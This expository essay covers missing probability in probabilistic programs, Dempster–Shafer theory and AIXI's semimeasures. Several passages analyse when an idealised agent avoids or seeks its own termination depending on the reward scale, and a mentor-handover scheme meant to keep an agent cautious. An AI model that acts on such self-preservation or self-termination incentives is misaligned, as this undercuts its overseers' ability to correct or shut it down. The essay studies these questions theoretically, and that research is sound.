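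Programs can also lose probability mass by running forever. *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jansen, Kaminski and colleagues, 2015) studies a program that enters an endless loop with probability 1/2. Otherwise it tosses two fair coins and observes that at least one landed heads. The endless loop removes a mass of 1/2, and runs with two tails, which fail the observation, remove 1/8, so 5/8 is missing from the output. The remaining 3/8 consists of 1/4 from runs where the second coin lands heads and 1/8 from runs where only the first does.

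They then ask for the probability that the second coin landed heads, and compare four calculations:

| Mass counted as heads | Mass divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, 1/4 | Every run that did not fail, 7/8 | 2/7 |
| Heads or endless loop, 3/4 | Every run that did not fail, 7/8 | 6/7 |
| Heads, 1/4 | Finished runs only, 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Heads or endless loop, 3/4 | Finished runs only, 3/8 | 2 |

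The last result is not a probability, so we can reject that calculation. Jansen and colleagues use the first, 2/7, for the probability that the program finishes with heads, and the second, 6/7, when not finishing should also count as success. The third, 2/3, treats a failed observation and an endless loop the same way, and Jansen and colleagues consider it meaningful only for programs that finish with probability one. Someone who knew the output and that 5/8 of the probability was missing, but not why it was missing, could calculate 2/3 but not 2/7 or 6/7.

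Klinkenberg, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Bayesian Inference for Loopy Probabilistic Programs using Generating Functions*, therefore track endless loops and failed observations separately. They leave mass missing for endless loops and record failed observations in an extra term, which they later remove by rescaling. In one of their examples, a program tosses a coin until it lands tails, but observes after each toss that it landed heads. Every run that would stop fails an observation, and the only run that passes them all is an endless series of heads, which has probability zero. Because they track the two separately, they can show that the whole loop is equivalent to a single observation that always fails.

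Failed observations can also affect a choice. In another program from Jansen and colleagues, a chooser gets control with probability 1/4 and sets a number to 5 or 2. Otherwise the number is 2. The observation is that the number is greater than 3. If the chooser picks 5, the conditional average is (5 × 1/4) / (1/4) = 5. If the chooser picks 2, every run contradicts the observation and the average is 0/0. Jansen and colleagues assume an adversarial chooser who wants the lowest average. This chooser picks 2, but only because they rank 0/0 below 0.

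### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's two doctors

Rescaling can mislead even when some mass remains. The best-known example comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from several sources. In this theory, a source can give mass to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. For example, a doctor who suspects either meningitis or a tumour, but has no view about which, can give mass to the pair.

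Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other. Each product goes to the possibilities that the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts as conflict. Writing k for the total conflict and m₁₂(X) for the products that go to a set X, *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules* gives the rule as

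m(X) = m₁₂(X) / (1 − k).

In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example in which two doctors examine the same patient, who has exactly one of three illnesses. The first doctor assigns a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, while the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour.

| | Concussion, 0.99 | Tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, 0.99 | 0.9801 (conflict) | 0.0099 (conflict) |
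| Tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099 (conflict) | 0.0001 (tumour) |

The conflict is 0.9999, which leaves 0.0001 for a tumour. Rescaling divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so a tumour becomes certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out that such results can be completely independent of the input masses. If both doctors had given a tumour 0.4, the rule would still have made it certain.

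This happens because each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero, which left a tumour as the only possibility. If each doctor instead gives the other's diagnosis 0.001 and lowers their own to 0.989, the products are 0.000989 each for meningitis and concussion, and 0.0001 for a tumour. After rescaling, the probability of a tumour is only about 0.05.

Defenders of the rule reply that it gives the right answer to the question Zadeh asked. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, argue that Dempster's rule is a form of probabilistic reasoning that extends Bayes' rule. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, recounts how Shafer justified the rule with a story about coded messages. Several people each pick a code at random, with known chances, and use it to send a true statement. We don't know which codes they picked, so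 we try every combination of codes and discard those whose decoded messages contradict each other.

In the doctors' case, the first message decodes to "meningitis" with chance 0.99 and to "tumour" with chance 0.01. The second decodes to "concussion" with chance 0.99 and to "tumour" with chance 0.01. If both messages are true and the patient has only one illness, both must decode to "tumour". The certainty is justified because we assumed both messages were true.

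The R Project's *Zadeh Example* reports Rolf Haenni's 2005 argument that the fault lies in how Zadeh modelled the situation. Its own version of the problem, which still uses Dempster's rule, puts the odds at about 50 to 1 against a tumour. This matches the result of a rule for cases where only one of the two sources may be right. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a different problem by allowing the illnesses to occur together.

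Haenni's diagnosis seems right, since few people would trust two doctors completely after they had disagreed this much. But someone has to notice the disagreement before changing the model, and the rescaled answer doesn't show it. A tumour gets probability 1 whether the conflict is 0.9999 or 0.84, which is the conflict when both doctors give a tumour 0.4. One could check the conflict before accepting an answer, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that there is no clear reason to accept a conflict of 0.6999 and reject one of 0.7001.

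Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, propose a much stricter test. They imagine a table with a row for each individual and a column for each source, and allow us to combine the sources only if we can fill in the table with the proportions each source gives and have no conflict in any row. If one source puts two thirds of the individuals in a group and the other puts one third there, at least a third of the rows must conflict. This test blocks the conclusion about the tumour, but it would also block ordinary learning. The agent gave A a probability of 0.74, so a camera that reports a B conflicts with it in 74 per cent of the rows.

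Wilson's defence of Dempster's rule does not cover anomalies. Wilson proves that it is the only rule that satisfies two constraints and two further assumptions. The constraints give zero probability to any contradictory combination and to any combination with a part that had probability zero. When the agent is certain of "A or B" and the camera reports a C, at least one constraint gives each combination zero, so the probabilities cannot sum to one. Wilson therefore restricts the proof to sources that leave at least one combination possible.

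### Smets's transferable belief model

In Philippe Smets's transferable belief model, the agent assigns conflicting mass to the empty set, which contains no possibilities, and does not rescale the remaining mass. After hearing both doctors, the agent has 0.0001 on a tumour and 0.9999 on the empty set. In *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2013) interprets this missing mass as the amount of contradiction in the agent's evidence. He traces the decision to give up rescaling to a discussion with Zadeh and Ronald Yager in an Acapulco restaurant in 1980.

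*About Updating* (2013) notes that the unscaled rule always applies, even to information that the agent's beliefs had ruled out. When the agent observes a C, all the mass moves to the empty set. Smets compares this state of complete contradiction to conditioning on an event of probability zero.

One of Smets's arguments against rescaling considers a random device that selects one belief state with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. Smets requires that updating this mixture give the same result as updating each state separately and mixing the results in the same proportions. Rescaling violates this requirement, which unscaled updating meets. But a Bayesian has good reason to reject the requirement, because evidence should change the proportions. After a B, the agent shifts weight towards H2, so the probability that the next symbol is an A falls to 0.59. Mixing the rescaled hypotheses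 in their old proportions would leave that probability unchanged at 0.74.

The hundred As also count against Smets's interpretation, since they leave almost as much mass missing as a real contradiction does. Smets could reply that the example misuses the model, because *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013) states that the model's masses are degrees of support with no underlying probabilities, and Smets leaves open whether the chances of a random device should count as support. That reply protects the model, but H1 and H2 do consist of chances, so an agent that uses them can't treat every large amount of missing mass as a warning.

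*Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) instead treats mass on the empty set as a sign that earlier expert opinions were inconsistent, not as a description of the current situation. It argues that if some experts turn out to be wrong, we should redistribute their mass among the others, because otherwise we weaken our belief in observations that nobody has contradicted.

Smets also connects the empty set to possibilities the agent never thought of, such as drawing an umbrella. Wilson answers that we can add one more possibility, "none of the others", and keep using ordinary methods. This catch-all would at least give the agent something to observe. Yager's rule instead treats the conflict as ignorance by moving it to the set of all possibilities.

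The biggest limitation of Smets's model appears when the agent has to act. *General combination rules* notes that the model only postpones the rescaling, because Smets turns masses into betting probabilities by dividing them by 1 minus the mass on the empty set. An agent that bets on the patient's illness therefore divides 0.0001 by 0.0001 and bets on a tumour as if it were certain. After a C, it again has to divide 0 by 0.

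The agent keeps a warning that Dempster's rule would have erased. Smets recommends responding to high conflict by looking for the least reliable evidence and discounting or removing it, but accepts that this requires information from outside the model. A designer could add a rule that the agent must CHECK whenever all the mass is on the empty set. Such an agent would not ignore a C, but its decision would come from the added rule. The missing mass alone gives the agent no basis for choosing between CHECK and CONTINUE, because all the mass is missing whichever action it takes.

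### The value of the gap

Missing probability can affect which action the agent chooses when more is missing for some actions than for others. Suppose the agent can WAIT, which gives a certain reward of 0.5, or PROBE the machine with an instrument. In the agent's model, the probe has ten equally likely outcomes. Eight produce an ordinary reading, and two violate a constraint that the agent treats as certain. The agent discards those two without rescaling the rest, so the ordinary reading has probability 0.8 and the remaining 0.2 is missing.

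If the reading pays r and the agent gives the gap a value of v, then PROBE is worth 0.8r + 0.2v. The choice depends on v:

| Payoff of the reading | Rescaled | Gap counts as 0 | Gap counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40, so WAIT | 0.32, so WAIT | 0.52, so PROBE |
| 0.6 | 0.60, so PROBE | 0.48, so WAIT | 0.68, so PROBE |

If a reading gives a reward of 0.4, the agent probes only if v, the value it assigns to the gap, is above 0.9. If the reward is 0.6, it probes if v is above 0.1. The gap is 0.2 in every case, and the subprobability does not determine v. An agent might take the gap to mean that its experience ends, that its model fails to predict, or that the best possible outcome follows, and each interpretation leads to a different way of valuing the gap.

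Valuing the missing probability at 1 can make the agent exploit a contradiction. When the reading pays 0.4, every result the model allows is worse than waiting, and the agent probes only because the cases it has discarded count as 1. If the missing probability is valued at 0 instead, the agent waits when the reading pays 0.6, even though every result the model allows is better than waiting.

Rescaling avoids both mistakes. It is the same as setting v to r, as though the discarded cases would have yielded as much as the others. But it hides the size of the gap, as it did with the two doctors. If 99 per cent of the probe's possible outcomes violated the constraint and the other 1 per cent yielded 0.6, PROBE would still be worth 0.60, and the agent would choose it on the basis of that 1 per cent.

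Experience may not correct a bad choice of v. Suppose the agent values the gap at 1, probes a hundred times, and gets the ordinary reading, with its payoff of 0.4, each time. It still values the next probe at 0.52, because it never observes the missing 0.2 of probability. If it also had a hypothesis with a smaller gap, each ordinary reading would shift weight towards that hypothesis and lower the value of PROBE. With only one hypothesis, it will go on probing.

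## Reading missing probability as the end of experience

An agent could take missing probability to mean that its experience may stop, after which it would receive no observations or rewards and never act again. This reading comes from the theory of AIXI, the idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI's hypotheses have missing probability even when nothing has contradicted them.

### AIXI and programs that stop

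In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe in *From AGI to ASI*, it plans using a version of Solomonoff's mixture that covers every computable environment. After each percept it updates the mixture, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, usually discounting later rewards. It explores only when it expects the resulting knowledge to increase its reward. AIXI can't be run on any computer, but no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments with AIXI's own weights.

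AIXI also treats its environment as something separate from itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them.

Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output. One might print As and Bs for a while and then halt, or enter a loop and never print again. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that no algorithm can identify all of these programs, so a designer can't remove them at the start. A program that has run for an hour without printing its next symbol may be about to print it, or may never print it. Telling these cases apart in general would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved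 impossible. A designer who discarded every slow program might discard the true one, so AIXI keeps them all.

Its hypotheses are therefore semimeasures. A semimeasure ν assigns each finite string x the probability ν(x) that the sequence begins with x. The continuations of x may have a total probability below ν(x), because the sequence might end after x. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) applies the same reasoning to random processes in general, assigning probability to finite as well as infinite sequences because a process may stop after a finite output.

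### Where the missing probability goes

The semimeasure loss at x is the probability that goes missing immediately after x:

L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xa), where the sum runs over every possible next symbol a.

Suppose ν assigns probability 0.10 to sequences that begin with AB, 0.05 to those that begin with ABA, 0.03 to ABB and 0.01 to ABC. The three continuations add up to 0.09, so L(AB) is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. An agent that has already seen AB divides this by 0.10 and gets a probability of 0.1 that no further symbol will arrive.

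Wyeth and Hutter prove an extension theorem for semimeasures ν that give the empty string probability 1. For each ν, exactly one ordinary probability P over finite and infinite sequences makes ν(x) the total probability of the sequences that begin with x. Under P, the probability of seeing exactly x and then nothing more is L(x). In the example, P gives the two-symbol sequence AB probability 0.01, so no probability is missing. Leonid Levin had defined probabilities over finite and infinite strings directly, and *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) notes that his definition is equivalent to using semimeasures.

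Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the theorem with an example that uses two symbols. The empty string has probability 1, and every string of n ≥ 1 symbols has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The two one-symbol strings have probability 1/4 each, so the remaining 1/2 is the probability that the sequence ends before its first symbol. No probability is missing after that, so a sequence that starts continues forever, like the tosses of a fair coin.

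The theorem shows that we can consistently treat the gap as a chance that the sequence ends, but not that we must. Wyeth and Hutter note that the semimeasure may have other extensions, but theirs is the only one that fits this interpretation.

### Death as a state with zero reward

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the semimeasure loss as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They define death only in terms of the agent's inputs and outputs. An agent is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action, so if the environment fails to produce a percept, the agent cannot act again. The definition is general because, for any pattern of death risks over time, there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

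Martin and colleagues compare missing probability with another way of representing death, a state that the agent can enter but never leave. They take an environment with missing probability and add a percept that the original never produces. This percept gets all the missing probability, carries a reward of zero and repeats forever once it appears. They prove that every policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the same value in the new environment as in the original.

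The proof divides the agent's possible histories by whether they contain the special percept. Histories without it have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments. In the others, every reward from the special percept onward is zero, so these extra steps contribute nothing. An agent that plans with semimeasures therefore behaves as if death led to a termination state worth zero, even though its designer never specified that value.

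This result depends on counting the rewards that the agent receives before it dies, which the original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon did not do. That definition adds up the rewards in histories of m steps, weights each total by the history's probability, and lets m grow without limit. This leaves out any history that ends early, along with its rewards. Leike and Hutter (2015) give an example with two actions in *On the Computability of AIXI*. The first action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the original definition the first action has a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second. Leike and Hutter observe that this formula "conditions on surviving forever", and replace it with one that counts every reward the agent receives before it dies. Martin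 and colleagues use the replacement.

### Self-preservation and the reward scale

Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices. Leike and Hutter point out that this holds only if the environment has no missing probability. Otherwise, the implicit reward for death stays at zero while all the other rewards shift.

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a nonzero value, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death, because that action is worth 0 and some other action is worth more. If all rewards are negative, the agent, which they call suicidal, takes the fatal action whenever it can, because that action is still worth 0 and every other action is worth less.

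Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows what happens when death is only a risk. At each step the agent can choose a safe action that pays 1 or a risky action that pays 2. Each time it chooses the risky action, the environment ends with probability 1/2 before paying anything. The agent multiplies the reward at step t by 1/2ᵗ. If it always plays safe, it gets

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

If it always takes the risk, it has only a 1/2ᵗ chance of living to collect the reward at step t, so that reward counts for 2 × 1/4ᵗ. The total is

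2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The agent prefers the safe policy, but it would not if we subtracted enough from both rewards:

| Added to every reward | Value of playing safe | Value of taking the risk | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Safe |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | Safe |
| −0.9 | 0.10 | 0.37 | Risky |
| −3 | −2 | −0.33 | Risky |

If the risky action could not end the environment, it would be worth exactly 1 more than the safe one in every row. With the risk, the agent's preference reverses once we subtract more than 0.5. Both rewards are still positive at that point, but a long safe life is worth so little that the agent loses almost nothing by risking it. An agent may therefore start risking its existence well before its rewards are bad enough to make it suicidal.

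Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use the reward scale for safety. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, and designers would not have to specify in advance which signs of dangerous ability should trigger this. They accept that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to end its existence. Judging by the perilous environment, such an agent would also favour risky actions long before it found a sure way to do so. A designer who wants to avoid this behaviour can add the special percept explicitly and choose its reward. Shifting all the rewards, including that one, would then not change the agent's choices.

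### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is. Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if it never has any missing probability, and risky otherwise. If the true environment is computable and safe, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero. This follows from the general result that its predictions converge to the truth.

The estimate also goes to zero in risky environments. Every risky environment has a safe counterpart, which we get by rescaling its predictions at each step so that they sum to one. The two give the possible percepts the same relative probabilities and differ only in the probability that a percept will arrive. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds of the risky environment against its safe counterpart never rise while the agent is alive. These odds fall every time the agent survives a step at which the risky environment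 gave it some chance of dying.

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death and that no step carries any. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9:

| Steps survived | Probability of the risky hypothesis | Estimated risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

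If the risky hypothesis is true, the actual risk stays at 0.1. The only event that could have raised the agent's estimate is its own death, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because the agent sees only histories in which it has survived.

The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly. At the start, it gives itself a 0.67 chance of surviving ten steps, after which it would assign the risky hypothesis a probability of 0.26. In the remaining 0.33 it dies, and the risky hypothesis is true in all of those cases. Averaged over all the cases, the probability of the risky hypothesis is still 0.5. But this is little help to the designer of an agent that really is in the risky environment, because experience will only make the agent more confident that the risky hypothesis is false.

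Martin and colleagues prove a stronger result for AIXI itself. In any computable environment, even a risky one, its estimated risk of death tends to zero along any fixed sequence of actions. The proof compares AIXI's predictions with those of the environment's safe counterpart, which is also among AIXI's hypotheses. The total expected squared difference between the two sets of predictions is finite, with a bound that depends on the safe counterpart's complexity.

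The convergence applies only to actions that the agent takes. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is like jumping off a cliff. The risky environment and its safe counterpart predict the same percepts for an agent that never jumps. Its odds between them therefore never change, and it can go on believing that jumping would kill it. AIXI becomes sure that it will live forever given the actions it takes, but not that it would survive every possible action.

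### Sending contradicted hypotheses to a termination state

AIXI discards any program that predicted a different percept from the one that arrived and rescales the weights of the rest, which is always possible with a universal mixture. It does not treat the contradiction as a death. The missing probability comes instead from programs that have agreed with every percept so far and may now stop producing output.

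A designer whose agent has only H1 and H2 could extend the idea to contradictions. The agent would move any probability that an observation contradicts to a termination state with a reward of zero. Its probabilities would always sum to one, and it would never divide by zero.

Treating the missing probability as a termination state doesn't affect the agent's choices as long as the hypotheses keep some probability. After a B, the hypotheses have a total probability of 0.26 and the termination state has 0.74. The termination state has zero reward, so each action is worth 0.26 times what it would be worth after rescaling, and the actions rank the same as they would for an ordinary Bayesian agent. A different reward for the termination state would add the same amount to every action's value, so it wouldn't change the ranking either.

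After a C, the termination state holds all the probability, so CHECK and CONTINUE are both worth 0. The agent is indifferent between them, which is one way of ignoring an anomaly. Giving the termination state a different value, such as −10, does not help, because both actions would then have that value.

The machine keeps printing. If the next symbol is an A, the agent has seen something that cannot happen in the termination state, where it has put all its probability. It can handle this second anomaly no better than the first. The C already showed that the agent's experience had not ended. By Martin and colleagues' definition, an agent dies at a step when no percept arrives, and the C was a percept.

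The termination state works better for contradictions that the agent is only considering. At the lever, any result other than an A would lead to termination and be worth 0 instead of the stored 1,000. Even if some repair gave those results a probability of 0.001, pulling the lever would be worth slightly less than 0.5. The agent would choose CHECK, which is worth 0.6, so it would not exploit the contradiction.

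However, this protection depends on zero being the bottom of the reward scale. If the designer subtracts 1 from every payoff, termination becomes the best possible outcome. In the earlier probe example, where the reading originally paid 0.4, WAIT is now worth −0.5 and PROBE is worth 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.48. The agent chooses PROBE because the 0.2 probability missing from its model counts as termination, which is still worth 0.

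### Objections to the death interpretation

Wyeth raises two objections in the essay *I "invented" semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. The first is that programs often stop at points where nothing destructive happens. For example, a program that copies another's output until the first C and then stops is only slightly longer than the program it copies, so AIXI gives it substantial weight. A program that stops after the 48,613th symbol has less weight because it must also contain that number. In general, AIXI expects sequences to end after histories that are easy to describe. The agent's destruction may be one such ending, since it can happen only once and is therefore easy to pick out, but the first C and the thousandth symbol are easy to pick out too. Wyeth finds it more natural to regard such points as places where a model breaks down.

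*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a precise measure of how easy a moment is to pick out. Ebtekar and Cohen imagine a universal computer that runs a random program while reading the agent's history. The stopping probability of a moment is the chance that the program halts after reading exactly up to that moment. Along any history these probabilities add up to less than one, so only a few moments can have high values. They treat the stopping probability as a measure of novelty. On this measure the first C would be much more novel than the 48,613th B, whether or not it harmed the agent.

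Ebtekar and Cohen use novelty to make an agent cautious. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers hypotheses under which it will receive a large negative reward, −L, forever. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which may be a human operator. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 99, a probability of just 0.02 triggers the handover. They prove that, for a large enough L, the agent's own planning will never be the first to cause an event with a sufficiently short description, so only a mentor can cause such an event for the first time. The same caution also keeps the agent from causing new events that would have been beneficial.

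Their hypotheses are semimeasures too, so they must assign a value to missing rewards. They choose 0 for simplicity, but expect their results to hold for any value from −L to 1, or if the agent rescales the remaining probabilities. They also describe a version that uses −L, which makes the end of the sequence the worst possible outcome. The semimeasure allows all of these choices, so giving termination a value of zero is a further assumption.

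Even if termination were worth −L, an agent that has moved all its probability to the termination state would be indifferent between its actions. Ebtekar and Cohen's handover rule would at least make it call the mentor, who could inspect the machine. As with Smets's model, the useful response would come from an added rule.

Wyeth's second objection is that an agent can die without its percepts ending. AIXI models the environment from outside, and its hypotheses do not describe the destruction of the computer that runs it. If something crushed its sensors and motors, it might expect black images forever and find that its actions no longer had any effect. A program that predicts this never stops printing, so it has no missing probability. AIXI could therefore plan sensibly around its own destruction without using the semimeasure loss.

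One could defend Martin and colleagues by taking their definition literally, so that death means only that the percepts stop. Their theorems then hold whatever causes the gap. But we could no longer use the semimeasure loss to judge when a physical machine is likely to be destroyed, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss and physical destruction tend to coincide. Wyeth adds that most results about AIXI assume a true environment that never stops, so the chance of an ending exists only in the agent's beliefs. If a program that stops has merely failed to predict what comes next, its missing probability represents ignorance about observations that will still arrive.

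## Reading missing probability as a failure to predict

In December 2025 Wyeth and Hutter proposed treating AIXI's missing probability as ignorance instead of a chance of death. They took up the question because they wanted AIXI to pursue goals other than reward. If an agent assigns a utility to every endless history, its designer has to decide how to treat hypotheses that describe only the beginning of a history.

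On this reading, the agent uses the mixture to combine predictions from many programs, some of which make no prediction at a given moment. It need not believe that the world is one of these programs. In *I "invented" semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth adds that any practical approximation of the mixture is missing additional probability, because some programs would print another symbol but have not yet had time to. It is reasonable to say that the agent has no prediction from those programs yet, but it would be strange to treat a slow computer as a risk of death.

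### The core of a semimeasure

Take the earlier prediction that gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.1, with 0.2 missing. If the gap represents ignorance, the missing 0.2 belongs to the three symbols, but the agent doesn't know how to divide it. The core of a semimeasure ν is the set of all ordinary probability distributions p that satisfy

p(E) ≥ ν(E) for every event E.

In this example, the core contains every distribution obtained by dividing the missing 0.2 among A, B and C. A's probability can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, B's from 0.2 to 0.4 and C's from 0.1 to 0.3, as long as the three sum to one.

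The core is a credal set, a set of distributions that the agent holds without assigning them probabilities. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) motivate credal sets by pointing out that an agent with a single distribution and little confidence in an event must have a lot of confidence in its opposite. With the core, the agent can commit 0.5 to A and 0.3 to "not A", and leave the other 0.2 uncommitted.

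For longer sequences, the probability missing after a string x can go only to continuations of x. In the earlier example, the 0.01 missing after AB could go to ABA, ABB or ABC, but not to any sequence that begins with B. The semimeasure loss therefore works like mass on a set of possibilities in Dempster–Shafer theory.

### The Choquet integral

An agent with a set of distributions has many expected values for each action and needs a way to choose between actions. The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s, gives a single number. If an action's payoff is always between a lowest value l and a highest value h, the integral is

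l + ∫ ν(payoff ≥ t) dt, where t runs from l to h.

The agent starts with the payoff it is sure to get. It then adds each further increase, multiplied by the probability ν assigns to getting at least the increased payoff. For an ordinary distribution, the result is the usual expected value.

Suppose A pays 1, B pays 0.5 and C pays 0.2. The agent is sure of 0.2. It gets at least 0.5 if the symbol is A or B, which has probability 0.7, and it gets 1 if the symbol is A, which has probability 0.5. The integral is

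0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.66.

We get the same number by giving the whole gap to C, the symbol with the lowest payoff: 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for their semimeasures, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected payoff among the distributions in the core. Wyeth pictures an adversary called Murphy, who gives the probability missing after each string to the continuations that are worst for the agent.

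In *Additive Representation of Non-Additive Measures and the Choquet Integral*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992) proved a related result for finitely many outcomes that shows where the worst case comes from. For a class of functions that includes these semimeasures, the integral is an average of minimum payoffs. In the example, the mass of 0.5 on A has a minimum payoff of 1, and the missing mass of 0.2, which could go to any symbol, has a minimum payoff of 0.2.

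Some other credal sets have a Choquet integral below their worst expected payoff. Chau and colleagues give a condition that prevents this:

ν(E or F) + ν(E and F) ≥ ν(E) + ν(F).

Semimeasures satisfy this condition because missing probability counts towards an event only if every outcome it could be assigned to is in that event. Any missing probability that counts towards at least one of E and F therefore also counts towards "E or F", and any that counts towards both also counts towards "E and F".

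### When ignorance and death give different values

AIXI's usual value adds up the rewards the agent receives before its percepts stop. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this value equals the Choquet integral if there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and one is zero. If a hypothesis stops predicting after some history, the worst continuation gives zero reward at every later step. The total is then the sum of the rewards so far, which is also what the agent would get if it died.

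The two readings differ when rewards are negative, because death still adds zero while the worst continuation adds the lowest reward at every step. Suppose each reward is between −1 and 0, and the agent chooses between two plans that last two steps. The steady plan gives a reward of −0.5 at each step, for a total of −1. The uncertain plan gives −0.5 at the first step. At the second step, it gives −0.25 with probability 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 of the probability is missing.

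If the gap means death, the uncertain plan is worth −0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.625, so the agent prefers it. If the gap means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, the missing half counts as −1. The plan is then worth −0.625 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.125, and the agent prefers the steady plan. The table also shows what happens if we add 1 to every reward:

| Rewards | Steady plan | Uncertain plan, gap as death | Uncertain plan, gap as ignorance |
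|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | −1 | −0.625 | −1.125 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

This shift reverses the agent's choice under the death reading, but under the ignorance reading both plans gain exactly 2, so the agent keeps the steady plan. Worst-case valuation therefore avoids the suicidal behaviour that Martin and colleagues found in agents with negative rewards.

However, the agent's choices now depend on which rewards its designer lists as possible. In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, the only possible rewards are 1 for the safe action and 2 for the risky one, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking the risk then has a value of 4/3, which is higher than its 2/3 under the death reading and the safe policy's 1. If the designer adds 0 to the list, the risky policy's value falls back to 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe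 action, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

Worst-case valuation also has an advantage in computability. A program approximates a number from below if it prints higher and higher lower bounds that converge to it. Suppose no utility is negative, and programs can approximate from below both the utility of each infinite history and the probabilities of the histories a policy leads to. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can then approximate the policy's Choquet value from below. The same holds for the value of the best policy.

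The result depends on valuing each gap by its worst continuation. If the designer gives finite histories other utilities, the calculation may need the size of each gap, which is the probability of a string minus the total probability of its continuations. A program can approximate these probabilities from below, but its estimate of the gap can fall as its estimates for the continuations rise. The death reading with negative rewards has this problem. Even with worst-case valuation, the agent can't determine which action is best from lower bounds alone. If it knows only that CHECK is worth at least 0.55 and CONTINUE at least 0.5, either could still be better.

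A best policy also has to exist. Wyeth and Hutter guarantee this by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make little difference. Without that condition, an agent might receive 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best.

### Solomonoff normalisation

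If missing probability is ignorance, the agent does not have to assume the worst about it. Solomonoff proposed giving it to the programs that still make predictions. With M for the universal mixture and two possible symbols, 0 and 1, the normalised probability that b comes after x is

M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Suppose half the weight is on programs that have stopped, and the other half is on programs that predict 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. Before normalisation, 0 has a probability of 0.45 and 1 has a probability of 0.05, so the missing probability is 0.5. Normalisation restores the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1.

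Wyeth mentions another way to remove the gap, which is to normalise each hypothesis separately before combining them. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. One gives the symbol 0 a probability of 0.5 and has the rest missing, while the other gives 0 a probability of 0.2 and 1 a probability of 0.8. Solomonoff's method gives 0 a probability of about 0.47, but normalising each hypothesis first gives it 0.6. The choice of method can therefore change which symbol is more likely.

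Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found a case in which Solomonoff's normalisation matters. In their main example, an adversary can choose every odd-numbered bit of an endless sequence, but each even-numbered bit copies the one before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11. The usual guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture does not apply, because the whole sequence may not come from a computable process. Yet a child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits. The problem resembles learning to label images, where the labels follow a simple rule but the images may not.

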